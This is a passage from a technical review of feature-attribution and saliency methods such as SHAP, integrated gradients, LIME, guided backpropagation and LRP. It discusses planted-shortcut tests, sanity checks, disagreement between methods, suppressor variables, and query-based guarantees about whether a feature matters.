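For r = 0.8, this is 70 per cent. SHAP's scores for watermarks clearly fell as r rose, as expected from the formula, but its scores for other artefacts did not. Zhou and colleagues find this concerning in a method that approximates Shapley values. But SHAP divides the output for one image, while the formula divides accuracy over many images, so the two need not agree.

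The distinction between explaining the model and explaining the data matters here too. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, IG, LIME, the gradient and other methods for crediting suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model remove noise from another feature. Suppose x₁ is the outcome plus noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. The model f = x₁ − x₂ then predicts the outcome perfectly, although x₂ alone does not predict it at all. A large score for x₂ could mislead a scientist looking for causes of the outcome, but it is correct for an auditor asking whether the model responds to x₂.

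### Planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented words into film reviews and online comments and let these words determine the label. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In the others, the label depended on a word that counted only if another was present, or on the order of two words. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, and an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word. The trained networks correctly classified at least 99.7 per cent of the test texts with planted words, while networks that had never seen the planted words got 50 per cent right.

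The table shows each method's precision, averaged over three data sets and three types of shortcut. Precision is the share of top-ranked words that were planted, counting only the top word for the simple shortcut and the top two for the others. A method that always finds one word of a pair but misses the other therefore has a precision of 0.5.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of the vector for each word) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
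| IG, baseline of zeros | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| IG, baseline of placeholder words | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The gradient found almost every planted word in BERT, and IG found almost every single-word shortcut in the LSTM, but neither method did well on both networks. Small choices also mattered, such as how to turn the gradient into one score per word. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is a list too. Treating this list as a vector and taking its length gave a precision of 0.98 for BERT, whereas averaging its entries, which lets positive and negative ones cancel, gave 0.42.

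These results don't contradict the theorem, because the shortcut tests are about which words the output depends on, not how it responds to a small change. IG was designed for something closer to the first question, so its success on the LSTM is what one would hope for. Its poor result on BERT doesn't confirm the theorem either, because much of the failure came from the choice of baseline. When Bastings and colleagues replaced the baseline of zeros with placeholder words, keeping the same network and shortcut, IG's precision rose from 0.29 to 0.71 for the single-word shortcut in short film reviews.

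Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to a network's internal summary of a text and which people sometimes read as attributions. They changed every article in a beer review to "the" if the label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The network was over 97 per cent accurate, so it must have used the articles. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention. By contrast, most of the networks trained to select a few words and classify the text from those alone picked out the articles almost perfectly. When Zhou and colleagues added other articles that did not predict the label, even these networks often selected some of those too.

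The language models in these tests are tiny compared with current ones. The best method for BERT was one of the worst for the LSTM, so there is little reason to expect either ranking to hold for a much larger model. Bastings and colleagues recommend choosing a method by taking the model one uses and planting in it the kind of shortcut one suspects. Zhou and colleagues give similar advice.

### Networks that ignore the signal

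An attribution that highlights a watermark helps an auditor only if it would not also highlight the watermark when the model ignores it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They classed a network as spurious if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85 per cent of its predictions to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10 per cent.

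For images with the tag, the experiment measured how closely each saliency map resembled a mask that highlights only the tag. A good method should produce maps with high similarity to the mask for the spurious network and low similarity for the normal network.

| Images | Gradient, spurious network | Gradient, normal network | IG, spurious network | IG, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
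| Knees | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

This planted test comes closest to the theorem's question about spurious features, because it measures whether scores can distinguish a network that uses a feature from one that doesn't. IG showed a moderate gap between the two networks for hands and almost none for dogs. A wide gap would have been evidence that the theorem matters little for trained networks. But the gradient, which the theorem does not cover because it is not complete, did no better overall. For dogs, its maps resembled the tag more closely when the network was normal. The combination of completeness and linearity is therefore probably not the main reason for these false alarms.

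Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. A normal network was trained without the tag, but the tag can still change its output without changing the predicted class. If it does, an attribution that gives the tag some credit is correct. Settling this would require measuring how much the output changes when the tag appears, as Bilodeau and colleagues did for single features.

Blur was harder to find than the tag or the stripes. All the methods struggled to show that a network relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. The failure on blur matters because a person inspecting the images would probably notice a tag without help.

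### When nobody knows what to look for

The auditor's hardest task is to discover a signal that nobody suspects, using images that may not contain it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the tag. They reasoned that if the maps look alike, the maps will not alert the auditor. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG. They conclude that the methods do not reveal the unknown signal.

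The numbers support this conclusion less well than it seems. By the paper's own rule of thumb, a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 is weak, so the maps of the two networks differed considerably, but not necessarily because of the tag. Two normal networks with different random seeds might differ just as much. *Signal or noise?* found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attribution maps of networks trained to classify the same heart recordings from different seeds, although all of them performed well. Without a comparison between two normal networks, Adebayo and colleagues' test can't show how much of the difference came from the tag.

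*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal an unknown signal and concludes, more hopefully, that some may. However, detecting a difference between two sets of maps is easier than recognising a problem in one set, and an auditor usually has no clean copy of the network for comparison.

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps help people spot a faulty model. They asked 54 participants to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients maps, it was 3 for both. Participants firmly rejected a network that had learned from wrong labels, but mainly because they could see its wrong predictions.

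In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues warned some of the 200 participants about possible spurious signals. Participants who saw no explanations gave the spurious network a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3 in both cases, compared with a 4 for the normal network. Adebayo and colleagues treat this as a failure because a 3 is not a rejection, but it is a point lower than the rating without maps, so the maps seem to have made people more cautious. Only the group that received the warning and used TCAV rejected the spurious network, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names in advance, such as the tag.

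## Do saliency maps fail for the reasons the theorems give?

Critics of saliency maps usually cite experiments in which the maps hardly depended on the network, contradicted one another or highlighted the wrong part of an image. The impossibility theorems do not explain most of these failures. Some of the worst maps come from methods that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover, and some maps that look wrong describe the model correctly.

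### Randomising the network

A map that explains a network should change when the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do, using Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

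In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained the small networks until each had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing about the images' true classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the features in a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that produces much sharper maps, failed both, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps from these two failing methods did not change however much of the network was random. This was partly because of a software bug. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that the bug had kept the maps identical when the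 early layers were randomised. In that paper's own experiments, guided backpropagation maps still did not change when the last layer was randomised.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for one photograph, the shape of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the absolute scores still correlated with the original ones. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Even in a linear model with random weights, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero and produces a noisy copy of the image. The scores responded to the randomisation, but someone looking only at the map's brightness could easily miss the change.

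### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had confounded the results. An MNIST image contains only one handwritten digit. A correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and the map of a random network may do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. Similar maps therefore do not show that the method is insensitive to the network.

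Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from a picture of the whole image. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A network trained on this task was about 77 per cent accurate. In the example maps, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. They concluded that this comparison with a random network gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

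Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the way the test measures change. Several of them had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the methods that later versions of the test had called into question. The test's measure, the structural similarity index, depends on the covariance between two maps, which is zero on average when the maps are independent noise. A method that returned random numbers would therefore score almost perfectly. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success on the test.

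They also pointed out that randomising the top layers of a network leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should be dark there both before and after randomisation. Units with large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and random weights give the first group a positive total. The formula of Binder and colleagues then puts the probability that the second group contributes more than the first at about 3 per cent at most.

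Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the network's behaviour does. They would use the test only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods by how much their maps change. This limit is sensible, but researchers do not always observe it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to an image classifier called HiT and infers from the low similarity between maps that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", although random noise would also have produced low similarity.

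### Why guided backpropagation copies the image

Neither objection explains why guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for different classes. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) traced this to a single change in how the method computes gradients.

Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal from the output back through the layers. At each ReLU unit, the signal continues only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also stops every negative signal.

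When four units with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) receive the two-pixel image x = (1, 0), only the first two are active. If the output adds the first and subtracts the second, the gradient is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which is orthogonal to the image. Guided backpropagation drops the negative term and returns (1, 1), which is closer to the direction of x. With many random units, the weights of the active ones are spread evenly around x, so their deviations cancel and their sum points in the direction of x. Guided backpropagation then returns a copy of the image, whichever class the user asks about. In the true gradient, the positive and negative terms balance and leave only noise.

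Nie and colleagues proved this for a random network with enough filters in a single layer. If each filter covers three by three pixels in colour, about a thousand are enough for a good copy. The small size of the filters matters greatly. In a network where every unit received the whole image, 70,000 units produced a worse copy than 64 filters did.

In a trained network the copy is only partial, because the convolutional layers remove patches that lack certain patterns, such as edges. Nie and colleagues compared VGG-16's maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images. The gradient map changed much more between classes than the guided backpropagation map did. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. This changed the gradient map a lot but left the guided backpropagation map almost the same.

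This helps reconcile the sanity checks with Yona and Greenfeld's results. Training on pairs of photographs could teach the convolutional layers to filter out baboons, and the copy would then show only the espresso. Guided backpropagation can depend on what the early layers have learned and still show nothing about how the later layers use it.

### Why other methods lose the class

LRP divides the output among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. One popular version counts only positive contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation use the same rule.

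At every layer, this rule multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the corresponding unit below and one third to the other. The relevance scores for a cat start as (1, 0) and those for a dog as (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After five layers they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the two maps are almost identical.

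Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices sends every starting point in the same direction. On 200 ImageNet images, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. The similarity was very close to 1 for the methods with this problem and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Of the methods they tested that modify backpropagation, only DeepLIFT passed. It lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as they pass back through the network. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the maps change when the weights are randomized, both for DeepLIFT and for all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified.

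These failures went unnoticed partly because ImageNet photographs usually show one object, so a map that always highlights the most prominent object looks right. The error becomes visible when someone asks about a second object in the same image.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, gave a single explanation for guided backpropagation, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and RectGrad. All four filter out negative terms during the backward pass, which moves the result closer to the input. The paper's theorem covers random networks with one hidden layer, like the original result, but allows more general weight distributions. Zheng et al. propose reading the maps as the part of the input that the network uses, rather than as scores. On that reading, a bright patch has passed the network's filters, but the map doesn't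 show which class the patch supports.

Such maps can still find important regions. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images and replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies. The network's output fell faster with guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with the gradient or IG. A map that copied the object's outline would do well on this test, because blurring the object harms the prediction whether or not the map depends on the class. A harder test, by Hooker and colleagues, deletes the highest-scoring pixels and trains a new network on what remains. Sixt and colleagues report that guided backpropagation and IG did equally badly in that test, and worse than choosing pixels at random. The new network may have learned from the shape of the deleted area, so the two results need not conflict, but neither test measures whether a score explains a particular class.

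### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost all of them thought the scores themselves could not be compared across methods.

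Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods on four data sets, two of them tabular, one of news articles and one of photographs. The table shows some of the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that estimates the scores from samples.

| Features | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Words | LIME with the others | 0.4 to 0.6 |
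| Words | KernelSHAP with the others | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Regions of an image | LIME with KernelSHAP | 0.90 |
| Single pixels | IG with SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

On the tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and IG agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity because complex models are harder to approximate. Complexity may contribute, but the methods formed the same two pairs on logistic regression, where no approximation is needed to rank the features.

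Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. The gradient of the probability is the weight wⱼ times a number that is the same for every feature. The IG score is wⱼ·(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) times a different number that is also the same for every feature. The two rankings differ because the gradient measures how the probability responds to a small change in a feature, while IG measures how much the feature's difference from its baseline x′ⱼ contributes to the change in probability.

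The near-zero correlation for pixels could have the same cause. If pixel values lie evenly on both sides of the baseline, IG multiplies each weight by a number that is negative as often as positive. If the ranking also keeps the signs, even a linear model would give a correlation near zero. LIME and KernelSHAP agree on regions because both switch regions off and fit a linear function to the results, though they weight the samples differently.

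The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues comes closest to explaining why attribution methods disagree, since lines fitted to a curved model in different neighbourhoods will generally differ. But it doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the gradient and integrated gradients rank features differently even when they are applied to the weighted sum in a logistic regression instead of the probability. The weighted sum is exactly linear, so the theorem rules nothing out in that case.

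How a method fills in missing features also matters. *GRANITE* (2026) gives an example in which the feature x₄ enters the model only through the term 2x₄. Marginal averages recover that term, while conditional averages add a curved term because x₄ correlates with another feature. The GRANITE method searches for regions of the input space where explanations from different methods agree.

Attribution methods still often disagree in current work on credit. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features for a credit-risk model. Their rankings of those eight had a correlation of 0.43 (Kendall's τ), which with so few features is compatible with no relation. LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

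People have no good way of choosing between such rankings. Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 86 per cent of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When KernelSHAP was one of the two methods, they chose it about two thirds of the time. It would be better to decide first whether the question is about level or slope, because that rules out some methods before anyone looks at the results.

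### Features unrelated to the outcome

Suppressor variables, like the pure-noise feature in the earlier example, can also receive high scores. Laboratory temperature is another suppressor variable if it distorts a blood test for a disease and a model uses it to correct the reading.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a case of this kind. Let z be 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for the rest, with equal numbers of each. The reading x₁ is z plus a normally distributed error, and the temperature x₂ correlates with that error but not with z. If both the error and x₂ have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the best model computes

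f = x₁ − 0.8·x₂

and diagnoses the disease when f is positive. The reading alone gives the right diagnosis for 84 per cent of patients and the temperature alone does no better than chance, but together they reach 95 per cent.

The gradient gives the temperature a score of −0.8. IG with a baseline of zero and marginal SHAP both give it −0.8·x₂. Wilming and colleagues derive formulas showing that several other methods also give it a nonzero score, including permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values worsens the predictions. The "pattern" method of Haufe and colleagues is an exception. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which for the temperature is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

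The score of −0.8 describes the model correctly, but a doctor would be wrong to infer from it that temperature is linked to the disease in the world. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) makes this distinction and calls such inferences invalid. Wilming and colleagues go further and propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Temperature would then need a score of zero, which would hide the model's response to it from an auditor. A single score therefore cannot both describe how the model responds to a feature and show whether that feature is associated with the disease.

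*Explainable AI needs formalization* extends the argument to discrimination, warning that a high score for a protected attribute, such as sex, need not mean that a model "uses" the attribute for prediction. The model may only be removing related variation from other features. But its output still changes when the recorded sex changes, and a person refused on that basis could reasonably say that the model used it. The warning is more convincing for recourse, because changing a suppressor variable, such as the laboratory's temperature, can improve the model's decision without improving the outcome it predicts.

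### X-rays and predictions by people

In medicine, researchers often compare saliency maps with what doctors see. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) summarises two such studies. Saporta and colleagues (2022) built the first human benchmark for saliency maps of chest X-rays, and all seven methods they tested, including Grad-CAM, did significantly worse than radiologists. Arun and colleagues (2021) found that the maps were more useful for the network InceptionV3 than for DenseNet-121, and that they reproduced poorly between the two.

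These results are a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease, but they are weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the networks. A network may base its diagnosis on a hospital tag or the patient's posture, and a correct map would then highlight a place that a radiologist would consider wrong. Two networks can also use different evidence, even if they differ only in their random seed, so their maps need not match. Grad-CAM maps can also be too coarse to outline a small lesion, because the last convolutional layer of a common network such as ResNet-50 divides the image into a seven-by-seven grid. To find out which cause applies, researchers could obscure the diseased area and measure how much the output changes.

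Another test of a map is whether it helps people predict what the network will do. In a user study by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), LRP maps helped participants notice some of the image features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. Günther and colleagues study the closely related question of what an explanation of one input reveals about others. Their theorems suggest that results would be poor for complex models. However, Günther and colleagues do not analyse LRP, and participants may also fail because they misread a map that contains useful information.

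### Which theorem matches which failure

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to methods that are both complete and linear, and guided backpropagation is neither. For a network that computes f = −max(0, x), the output falls by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, but guided backpropagation discards the negative signal and gives x a score of 0. It can also give different scores to networks that compute the same function. At x = 1, it gives x a score of 1 if the network is written as max(0, x) and 2 if it is written as 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x).

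The version of LRP that counts only positive contributions is complete in a simple case but not linear. For f = x₁ − x₂ at (3, 1), it gives x₁ the whole output of 2 and x₂ nothing. At (3, 2), the score of x₁ falls to 1, although x₁ has not changed. Sarpong and Commey's survey marks LRP as both complete and linear, but this version is not linear. Like the gradient, Grad-CAM is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it either. Han and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM from their framework because these methods do not fit a simple function to the model.

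No theorem is needed to show that a saliency map that did not depend on the network at all would be useless for any question about it, since any test based on the map would be random guessing. The results of Nie and colleagues and of Sixt and colleagues explain, for particular backpropagation rules, why some popular methods come so close to producing such maps.

| Failure | Methods affected | Cause | Matching theorem |
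|---|---|---|---|
| Map hardly depends on later layers or on the class | Guided backpropagation, RectGrad | Removing negative signals turns the map into a partial copy of the image | Nie and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, for random networks |
| Map hardly depends on later layers or on the class | LRP with positive contributions only, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation | Products of non-negative matrices lose the starting point | Sixt and colleagues |
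| Map of a random network still looks like the image | IG, gradient times input | The method multiplies by the pixel value, and the display drops the signs | None |
| Methods rank features differently | Gradient and SmoothGrad against IG; LIME against SHAP | Level or slope, choice of neighbourhood, treatment of missing features | Han and colleagues, in part |
| Credit to a feature unrelated to the outcome | Gradient, IG, marginal SHAP, permutation importance | The model uses the feature to remove noise, and the user infers a link in the world | None of the impossibility theorems |
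| Poor location of disease on X-rays | Seven methods, including Grad-CAM | Not settled: the map, its resolution or the network's use of other evidence | None |
| Little help in predicting new outputs | LRP | Not settled: limited information or misreading | Possibly Günther and colleagues, who do not analyse LRP |

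## What can be guaranteed about a feature's effect, and at what cost?

If a model's output cannot change too fast, someone who can run the model can find out for certain whether one feature matters near an input, often with a handful of queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. A user can also prove from SHAP scores that a feature is irrelevant, but this requires scores for many inputs, including some that never occur.

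### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a positive result about spurious features for users who can run the model. Suppose the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. The user wants to distinguish a model whose output stays constant as a feature moves through a range of length δ from one whose output shifts by at least ε somewhere in that range. To test this, the user draws n values from the range at random, runs the model on each, and concludes that the feature has an effect if any output differs from the original.

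A constant model never triggers the test, so its specificity is 1. If the output does shift by ε at some value t, it cannot return to its original level within a distance of ε/L from t. The model therefore responds throughout an interval of length 2ε/L, and each query has a chance of 2ε/(Lδ) of landing there. The probability that at least one of n queries does so is

Sensitivity ≥ 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

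For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, so five queries find the effect with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent.

Two details of the result need correcting. In the paper's main text, the test reports only differences greater than ε, but the proof counts any difference. Under the main text's rule, the test would always miss a model whose output shifts by exactly ε. The proof also assumes that the whole interval around t lies inside the range. If the output is flat until the last fifth of the range and then rises to its peak at the end, only half of the interval lies inside the range. Each query succeeds with probability 0.2, so five queries find the effect only 67 per cent of the time.

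Evenly spaced queries avoid this problem. If the user queries the model at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the range, every value in the range is within 0.0083 of a query. The output must still differ from its original level anywhere within 0.01 of t, so these three queries always detect such an effect.

The same approach works for recourse. Three evenly spaced queries above the current value and three below it estimate the average output on each side to within 0.0042. If the two estimates differ by more than 0.0083, the user knows for certain which direction is better.

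### Several features at once

With ten features that can all change together, a random query must land close enough to t in every feature. In their appendix, Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of this as (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ for p features, where L now limits the change in output relative to the largest change in any one feature. For p = 10 this is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. By this formula, 20,000 queries give an 88 per cent chance of finding the effect, and 22,000 give 90 per cent. If the peak is in a corner of the range, the probability per query falls to 0.2¹⁰, and the user needs about 22 million queries for a 90 per cent chance.

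With 10 features, a grid with three values per feature gives certainty with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries. No other choice of inputs can do this with fewer, because the range has room for 59,049 separate peaks of height 0.01, counting those cut off by its edges. A model can have any one of these peaks and be flat everywhere else, so a user who leaves even one possible peak unqueried could miss the model's only response. With 20 features, the grid needs about 3.5 billion queries. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general lower bound that also grows exponentially.

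Changing ten features one at a time takes only 30 queries, but it can miss effects that require two features to change together. If f = min(x₁, x₂) and both features are 0, raising either one alone leaves the output at 0, while raising both increases it. A user who doesn't know which combination to try therefore needs the most queries. An auditor who suspects a particular watermark can add or remove all its pixels together, which takes one extra query per image.

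The guarantee also depends on knowing L. If the user can establish only that L is at most 10, the original formula requires 57 random queries instead of 5 for a 90 per cent probability with a single feature, and ten features need ten billion times as many queries as before. No value of L works for decision trees, because the output jumps at every split. Someone with access to the trees can instead list the splits within the range and run the model once between each neighbouring pair, which gives an exact answer for one feature.

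### A zero score on all the data

Scientists often want to know whether a feature matters anywhere in their data, not just near one input. They commonly average each feature's absolute SHAP scores over the data set and focus on the features with the highest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, collected examples from several sciences, including a study that used these averages to pick the top 20 of 48 medical variables for predicting physiological age. They asked whether a feature with a tiny average is safe to discard.

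A model can depend on a feature even if the feature's SHAP score is exactly zero at every point in the data. In an example by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the data form a ring in the plane and the model clearly depends on both coordinates, but the first coordinate has a SHAP score of zero all around the ring. This is possible because marginal SHAP mixes the coordinates of different points, and many of these mixtures lie off the ring, where the model can take any values without affecting a real prediction. SHAP scores are linear in the model's outputs, so they used linear programming to find values that make the model's dependence on the first coordinate as large as possible while keeping that coordinate's scores at zero on the data.

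A smaller example is easy to check by hand. Let the data consist of four equally common points on a circle, and let the model be

f = x₁·(1 − 4x₂²)

| Data point (x₁, x₂) | Output | SHAP score of x₁ | SHAP score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output equals x₁ on all the data, yet x₁ always scores zero and x₂ receives the entire attribution. At (1, 0), switching x₁ second raises the output from an average of 0 to 1. Switching it first means averaging over the values of x₂ in the data, and x₂ is 1 or −1 half of the time. Because the model outputs −3 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average falls from 0 to −1, and the two contributions cancel. A scientist who discarded x₁ because of its scores would lose the only feature that distinguishes an output of 1 from an output of −1.

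### Zero scores on every combination

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a condition for when a feature can be safely discarded. It uses the extended support, which is the set of all combinations of feature values that each occur somewhere in the data, even if they never occur together. In the example, this set has nine points because each feature can be −1, 0 or 1. Their Theorem 6 shows that a feature's SHAP score is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model does not depend on the feature there. Since the extended support contains the real data, a feature that meets this condition is irrelevant on the real data too. In the example, x₁ has a score of −2 at (1, 1), so it correctly fails the condition.

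With two features the proof is short. Let g(x₁) be the average output with x₁ fixed and x₂ drawn from the data, and r(x₂) the average with x₂ fixed and x₁ drawn from the data. If m is the overall average, the score of x₁ is

φ₁ = ½ · [f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₁) − r(x₂) − m]

If this is zero for every combination, then f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₁) = r(x₂) + m. Averaging both sides over x₂ turns f(x₁, x₂) into g(x₁) and the right-hand side into a constant. So 2g(x₁) is constant, and f depends only on x₂. When the scores are zero only on the real data, the equation may hold for only some values of x₂, and this averaging step fails. In the four-point example, the equation holds for x₁ = 1 only when x₂ is 0.

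For more features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues write the SHAP score as Af − Bf. Af is a weighted average of the terms in which feature j has its actual value, and Bf is the same average of the terms in which it does not. Bf cannot depend on the feature, so if the score is always zero, Af cannot depend on it either. It follows that f does not depend on the feature, provided that A is invertible and maps functions that don't depend on the feature to functions that also don't depend on it. Invertibility is hard to prove because A combines many averaging operations whose order matters when features correlate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a result from Lie theory to write these operations as triangular matrices in a single basis. One operation leaves f unchanged and the others have no negative entries on the diagonal, so A has a strictly positive diagonal and is invertible.

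### Small scores and shuffled columns

Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They shuffle each column of the data table independently, which breaks the correlations between features but keeps each feature's values, and compute SHAP scores on the shuffled table. If the model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the average absolute score of feature j is at most ε, then some function that does not use feature j approximates the model on the shuffled distribution with a mean squared error below d²ε.

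This bound can be very weak. With 20 features and an average score of 0.001, it is 0.4. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is uninformative. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01, where predictions are typically off by 0.1, would require an average score of at most 0.000025.

The factor d² allows for interactions among all the features. When features are independent, SHAP divides each interaction equally among its members, so a feature that matters only through an interaction of 20 features gets a twentieth of it. If a scientist can justify assuming that no interaction involves more than two features, the same calculation gives a much more useful guarantee of 4ε (0.004 in this example) instead of d²ε.

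Most users estimate SHAP scores with KernelSHAP, and nobody has proved how close its estimates are to the exact scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem by proving a version of the theorem for KernelSHAP itself, with an extra term for the error from using a finite sample. Users can keep the same software but need to shuffle the columns first.

### The price of impossible inputs

A score of zero proves that a feature can be discarded, but a feature that is not needed can still get a high score. Shuffling produces inputs that never occur, such as the children with driving licences in Rozenfeld's example, and the model's behaviour on them can raise the score. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model computes f = x₁. A scientist could replace x₁ with x₂ without changing any real prediction. But x₁ gets a large score because the two features differ on shuffled data,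 so the scientist cannot use the test to justify discarding it.

A more serious weakness of the approximate guarantee is that it limits the average error on shuffled data, and real inputs may make up only a small part of that distribution. If ten yes-or-no features always agree, and "yes" and "no" are equally common, then after shuffling all ten agree in only 2 of 1,024 cases. An average squared error of 0.001 on the shuffled data could therefore mean an average squared error of about 0.5 on the real data.

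The user can also measure this more directly by replacing feature j in each shuffled row with a value drawn at random from its column and comparing the two outputs. Half of the mean squared difference equals the smallest error that any function without feature j can achieve on the shuffled distribution. This takes two runs of the model per row and estimates the error itself instead of a bound with a factor of d². The user can also replace the feature in real rows, which creates fewer impossible inputs because the other features keep values that occur together. In the four-point example, replacing x₁ = 1 with −1 in the row (1, 0) reveals the effect that the SHAP scores miss.

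Bhattacharjee and colleagues agree that better methods exist for discarding features. They wanted to make a common practice valid, and shuffling does so when scores are exactly zero. When scores are small and the data are strongly correlated, I would not rely on shuffling without the direct check.

### One input and all inputs

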